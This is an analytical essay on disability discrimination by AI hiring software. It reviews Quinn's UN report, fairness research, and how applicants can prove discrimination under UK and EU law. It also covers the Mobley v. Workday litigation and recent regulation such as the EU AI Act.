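Statistical parity and individual fairness are measured on the results of whatever test the employer has chosen, whereas reasonable accommodation changes the test or the job for one person. Trewin's five applicants may not all need the same change, since extra time might be enough for one while another needs a written description of a chart. Quinn says AI hiring bypasses accommodation, both when software flags disability as a presumed lack of fit (paragraph 24) and in automated interviews (paragraph 34). A fairness check on the system's output cannot correct for this, because the employer has no record of how the applicant would have performed with the adjustment. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that norms of equal treatment, which suit race and gender, fit disability less well.

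*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviewed 1,570 papers and found only eight that focused on discrimination against disabled people. It describes a proposal by Buyl and colleagues to build accommodation into hiring software, which could process sign language in video interviews or ignore career gaps for applicants with a history of illness. This would help people with common and predictable needs, but they would have to disclose a condition, and a fixed adjustment for each category of disability falls short of the individual assessment that the CRPD calls for.

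AI can fit one person's needs more closely when that person controls it. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, has speech that strangers find hard to understand. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) trained two versions of Whisper on a few hundred recordings of his voice. The larger version's word error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12%. Condado then built a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice. The recordings never left his own equipment, so he did not have to give sensitive data to a company. The study tested only one speaker, who has a doctorate and long experience of building such tools, so it does not show how well the method would work for others. But an employer could let an applicant use such an app in an interview as an ordinary accommodation, without changing its own software.

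### Quinn's two proposals

Quinn does not say how an employer should choose candidates for his parallel, non-algorithmic hiring track (paragraph 46), and the track's effect depends on the method. If Trewin's employer chose 10% of applicants at random, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five got in. If it admitted only those who asked for an accommodation, all five could get in, but being on the track would suggest that they were disabled. It would be better to let anyone join without giving a reason and fill the remaining places at random, without telling recruiters who had asked to join.

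The track would let applicants explain themselves to a person, but that person may also be prejudiced, as the experiments with human employers found. The employer would have to check the results of both tracks.

In paragraph 76(e), Quinn suggests that AI could flag when someone needs an accommodation, subject to their right to privacy. This could help an applicant who does not know what to ask for. But a tool that works by watching how people behave has to infer something close to a disability. In *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), accessibility specialists warned the US government that software can detect disability from data as ordinary as mouse movements. Someone could then use the result to deny a person work or housing without that person knowing, perhaps before they have a diagnosis. A flag that reached the hiring model could also trigger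 the prejudice that Kamruzzaman and Kim found.

Looking for faults in the test would be safer. Software can check whether a screen reader can read every question, and the employer can offer everyone extra time. Trewin also recommends systems that recognise outliers, so that a person can take over when a prediction is likely to be unreliable. This requires no diagnosis, but the stigma would return if an employer counted being an outlier against an applicant.

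### The objection from justice

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, question whether fairness is the right aim, arguing that it leaves in place the institutions and standards that put disabled people at a disadvantage. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Its training data come from children already diagnosed, who include too few girls and children from ethnic minorities because doctors have tended to overlook them. More varied data might correct that imbalance, but the software would still add to psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic. Bennett and Keyes also question whether an earlier diagnosis always helps the child, given the stigma and harmful treatments that can follow.

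*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) makes a related case from political philosophy. Fairness research often treats injustice as a matter of how a system distributes resources, such as loans or jobs. The economist Amartya Sen objected to such theories because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. In the UN Committee's example, a wheelchair user gains little from being invited to an upstairs interview in a building with no lift. Sen proposed comparing what people are actually able to do and be, which would mean assessing the building's accessibility as well as the shortlist.

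Bennett and Keyes concede that fairness is "an improvement over inaction", but they consider it "highly dangerous" to make it the centre of the debate. Binns and Kirkham accept much of this criticism but reply that fairness methods can still reduce some harms if there are enough data on disabled people, their privacy is protected and wider reforms continue. The objection is strongest against a system like the autism detector, where greater accuracy could increase the harm. It is weaker against correcting an interview system that misjudges people with speech impairments, because those applicants need work now and the correction does not stop anyone from pursuing wider reform.

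## Proving discrimination by an opaque system

An applicant who suspects that software rejected them because of a disability needs evidence, which Quinn thinks is often nearly impossible to get. In paragraphs 27 and 70 to 72 of his report, he blames secrecy, complexity, missing records and trade agreements. He treats these obstacles as a single lack of transparency, but they have different causes, and removing one may leave the others in place.

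### Why the evidence is missing

Vendors keep their code and scoring rules secret to protect them from competitors. A court can order a vendor to show them to experts in confidence. Quinn's footnote on the secrecy of code cites *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents*, a 2021 English case, but that case was about whether a patent application could name an AI system as the inventor. He also lists patent licensing as a barrier. Licensing may hinder rival developers, but it conceals little, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it.

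Even if every vendor published its code, the complexity of these systems would still make their decisions hard to explain. A large language model contains billions of numerical parameters, and reading them does not reveal why it ranked one résumé below another. Researchers can instead test the system with experiments, as Wang and colleagues did with matched résumés. A rejected applicant usually can't run such tests because they have no access to the employer's system.

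Missing records are harder to overcome. An employer may delete applications, or never ask about disability, because of concerns about data protection. Even an expert with full access to the software could not then compare how disabled and non-disabled applicants fared. Binns and Kirkham reply that organisations cannot easily use privacy as an excuse for not checking, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them collect disability data for testing. This argument may persuade employers to keep better records in future, but it doesn't restore those already deleted.

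Trade agreements are a weaker obstacle to proving discrimination than Quinn suggests. He argues that their confidentiality terms help make equal treatment "difficult if not impossible" to enforce, and one of his two examples is chapter 19 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. That chapter stops a government from demanding source code as a condition of letting a company sell its software. But it allows regulators and courts to require the code for a specific investigation or case, and it does not apply to government procurement. It therefore limits routine inspection before sale much more than it limits access to the code in a later lawsuit.

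### Article 30(3) and intellectual property

Quinn uses article 30(3) of the CRPD to argue for overcoming commercial secrecy. The article requires states to ensure that intellectual property laws are not an "unreasonable or discriminatory barrier" to disabled people's access to cultural materials. In paragraph 56 he writes that "it is suggested" that this rebalancing of intellectual property and access extends beyond culture. In paragraph 72 he writes that states "certainly have ample space" under the article to apply the rebalancing to AI, although he has added no further legal argument.

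Quinn's precedent is the 2013 Marrakesh Treaty, which created copyright exceptions so that people who cannot read ordinary print can have accessible copies of books. It gives him limited support. Books are plainly cultural materials, yet states still negotiated a separate treaty about them. The treaty also addressed a different problem, since a copyright exception lets someone copy a book already on sale, whereas a rejected applicant needs a company to reveal what it has kept secret.

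Article 30(3) also requires states to act "in accordance with international law", which includes their trade agreements. States do not need to rely on the article to require disclosure, since nothing in the CRPD protects trade secrets. Quinn could have argued that states must require it under their duties to guarantee effective legal protection against discrimination (article 5) and access to justice (article 13). Those duties would support confidential disclosure to a court or regulator, though not necessarily publication.

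### Small numbers

Even complete records may not settle whether a system discriminates. If each applicant has the same chance p of reaching a shortlist, and each selection is independent of the others, the probability that none of n applicants gets through is:

(1 − p)^n

If the selection rate is 2%, the probability that all five of Trewin's assistive-technology users would be rejected without any discrimination is 0.98^5, or about 90%. It takes 149 such applicants to bring that probability below 5%, which would mean 30 vacancies at five applicants each. An investigator would need about 1,000 such applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a system that only halved their chances of selection.

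These figures are only a guide, because real applicants do not all have the same chance and rates differ between jobs. The 5% threshold is a statistical convention, not a legal standard. An investigator can get stronger evidence by examining an earlier stage of selection. If half of all applicants pass the online test, a fair test would fail all five assistive-technology users only about 3% of the time.

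### What UK law asks of a claimant

A claimant may not need such statistics. Binns and Kirkham set out three claims under the UK's Equality Act 2010 that could apply to an AI system, and none requires the claimant to explain how the software works. (UK law says "reasonable adjustment" for reasonable accommodation.)

| Claim | What a job applicant must show | Employer's possible defence |
|---|---|---|
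| Indirect discrimination | A practice disadvantages people with the same disability, including the applicant | The practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
| Failure to accommodate | A practice puts the applicant at a substantial disadvantage compared with non-disabled people | It took reasonable steps, or could not have been expected to know of the disability |
| Discrimination arising from disability | The employer treated the applicant unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, such as a career gap | The treatment was proportionate to a legitimate aim, or it could not have been expected to know of the disability |

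Indirect discrimination requires that a practice causes a disadvantage, but the claimant does not have to explain why it does. The UK Supreme Court established this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a promotion test that older and minority ethnic staff failed more often for reasons nobody had identified. The rule greatly helps claimants when a system is too complex to explain. Binns and Kirkham say that statistics are optional too, but the staff in *Essop* had figures on pass rates. Someone with neither figures nor an explanation would need other evidence, such as a demonstration that a screen reader cannot get through a test in the time allowed.

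A claim for failure to accommodate avoids the problem of small numbers, because one person's case is enough. One of Trewin's five applicants could show that the timed test put them at a substantial disadvantage without knowing how the other four did. The employer would then have to take reasonable steps to remove it, and a step can be reasonable even if there is "just a prospect" that it will work. But an employer has this duty only if it knew, or should have known, about the disability, so an applicant who kept it private may have no such claim. Service providers such as banks, by contrast, have to plan for disabled customers they have not met.

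A claim of discrimination arising from disability suits many cases in which software relies on a misleading proxy. If software marks down a career gap caused by cancer treatment, the applicant does not have to compare themselves with anyone else, and the gap need only have had a "more than trivial" influence on the result. The employer must have had reason to know about the disability, but need not have known that it caused the gap. Binns and Kirkham describe this claim as distinctive to the UK, so disabled people elsewhere may not have it.

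### When the employer has to prove its case

The Equality Act also shifts the burden of proof. Once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it shows that it did not discriminate. EU employment law has a similar rule, and the CRPD Committee recommends one to all states in its general comment on equality. Once the burden shifts, the system's opacity harms the employer, which has to defend a decision it may be unable to explain.

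The European Court of Justice applied this reasoning to an opaque pay system in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. Employees could not tell how their employer had calculated their pay. The court ruled that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Again, the claimants first needed figures showing the difference in average pay.

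An employer's silence does not always help a claimant prove discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could count as evidence of discrimination. The UK Supreme Court was less favourable to claimants in *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), confirming that they must prove the initial facts and that tribunals do not have to draw conclusions from an employer's failure to provide evidence.

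### Using data protection law to get evidence

Some of those initial facts may be in the claimant's file. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. According to Binns and Kirkham, this covers what they supplied, what the system recorded about their behaviour and what it derived from analysing this data. A rejected applicant might learn that the software recorded a slow response time and gave them a low score for it. They can correct factual errors or add missing context, but an inference such as "low motivation" may count as an opinion, which is harder to correct.

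If an important decision was fully automated, the person can also ask for meaningful information about its logic, contest the result and have a human reconsider it. They do not have to show discrimination first. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept the rights to contest them and have a human intervene.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on commercial secrecy in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of which data went into such a decision and how they were used, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.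 The ruling achieves for personal data much of what Quinn sought from article 30(3).

An applicant who obtains their own data learns nothing about other applicants, so this access is more useful for an accommodation claim than for a statistical one. Organisations can sometimes act where individuals cannot. Binns and Kirkham cite SyRI, software that the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. Digital rights groups and trade unions successfully challenged it in court.

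These rights have an effect only when someone uses them. Binns and Kirkham consider weak enforcement the main problem with disability discrimination law, because disabled people usually have to bring cases themselves and few can find a lawyer. In UK employment tribunals each side normally pays its own costs, but someone who sues a service provider in the county court may also have to pay the provider's costs.

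Many people never consider making a claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys that put the share of US employers using AI in hiring above 80%. Yet there has been little litigation, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI. The "handful" of complaints and legal actions that Quinn found in 2021 is therefore weak evidence of how often harm occurs.

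### The disability claims against Workday

The main US test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action against a company whose software screens applicants for other employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. His disability claim survived two rounds of motions to dismiss, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

Another plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, the trade publication HR Dive reported. The judge let the plaintiff try again, but she still faced the black box problem of having to describe the workings of software she could not inspect.

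According to HR Dive, the new complaint linked the plaintiff's rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed the claim to proceed. Claims Journal describes it as being about "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. The plaintiff reached this stage by using what she knew about her own career, without having to examine how the system worked internally.

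She has not yet had to prove it. The lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the question at this stage is whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true. Workday says the claims are false, its customers make the hiring decisions, and its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits. The last point does not fully rebut a claim about proxies such as career gaps. In July 2026 the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the case stayed in her court.

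Suing the vendor could also help when one employer has too few disabled applicants to reveal a pattern. An employer may see only five screen-reader users, but a company that screens applicants for many employers may have records of thousands. Those records would help only if they show who was disabled, or at least who had the career gaps that the plaintiff describes.

### Quinn's recommendations and what followed

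Most of Quinn's recommendations aim to prevent discrimination before anyone has to prove it. In paragraph 76(c) he asks states to consider a moratorium on the systems that pose the greatest risk, possibly including facial and emotion recognition, until adequate safeguards exist. A moratorium would deal with all the obstacles at once, because developers would have to show that a system was safe before selling it. It could also block useful products, such as an app that tells a blind person who has entered the room. Asking states only to "consider" a moratorium is milder than the "red lines" Quinn had said he expected to propose.

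Governments have acted on a narrower version. The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. In September 2026, a cross-party parliamentary committee in the UK recommended prohibiting AI for "emotional inference", according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee also wanted to require approval before the use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

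To deal with missing records, Quinn recommends that businesses consult disabled people's organisations and assess how every new AI tool affects disabled people. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover much of the software used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, will require developers to check their data for bias and build in automatic record-keeping. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). Until then, disabled people in the EU have to rely on older equality and data protection law.

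Quinn also wants businesses to publish accessible information about how their systems work. He does not specifically ask them to tell each person when a system has been used on them, although people who do not know this cannot use their other rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, identifies this lack of awareness as a problem and recommends a legal duty to disclose the use of AI that significantly affects people and to explain its purpose. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that having a human in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight, which supports Quinn's concern about officials who accept an output uncritically.

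The committee can only recommend laws, and the government had two months to respond. The committee's report also gives disabled people little prominence. Its summary names Black and minority ethnic people as a group at particular risk but does not mention disability. A law that followed the committee's proposals would still help disabled people, but regulators might not test for problems specific to them.

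Procurement may be the quickest way to open these systems to scrutiny, since a government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a new law. Quinn wants states to buy only AI systems that comply with human rights. A contract could require the vendor to supply test results for disabled users and let auditors inspect the system, which would overcome commercial secrecy. These contracts would not directly affect private employers, though a vendor that improved its product for a government might sell them the same version.

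Quinn recommends that businesses supplement legal remedies with accessible ones outside the courts for people who cannot afford to sue. A rejected applicant could then get a human review or another test within days. But a company that runs its own complaints process has an interest in the result, so he also asks states to help disabled people's organisations monitor AI and challenge harmful uses. The UK committee proposed an independent regulator that could impose sanctions.

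Quinn asked the CRPD Committee to consider a general comment on what the treaty requires of states and companies in relation to AI. By August 2026, the Committee had not adopted a general comment devoted to AI. It has raised AI with individual parties to the treaty, including in its 2025 observations on the EU. It also asked the UK how it had ensured that AI tools "did not have inherent biases", according to Privacy International's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. Such exchanges put pressure on one government at a time, but the Committee could use a general comment to tell every state how much evidence a company should keep and when it must disclose it.

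A joint statement by 65 countries in July 2026 focused on accessibility, which Quinn had ranked below discrimination. Accessible software would prevent some of the harm. Trewin's five applicants, for example, would lose less time on a test designed for screen readers. But it would not help an applicant find out whether a model had lowered their score because they had spent a year in medical treatment.
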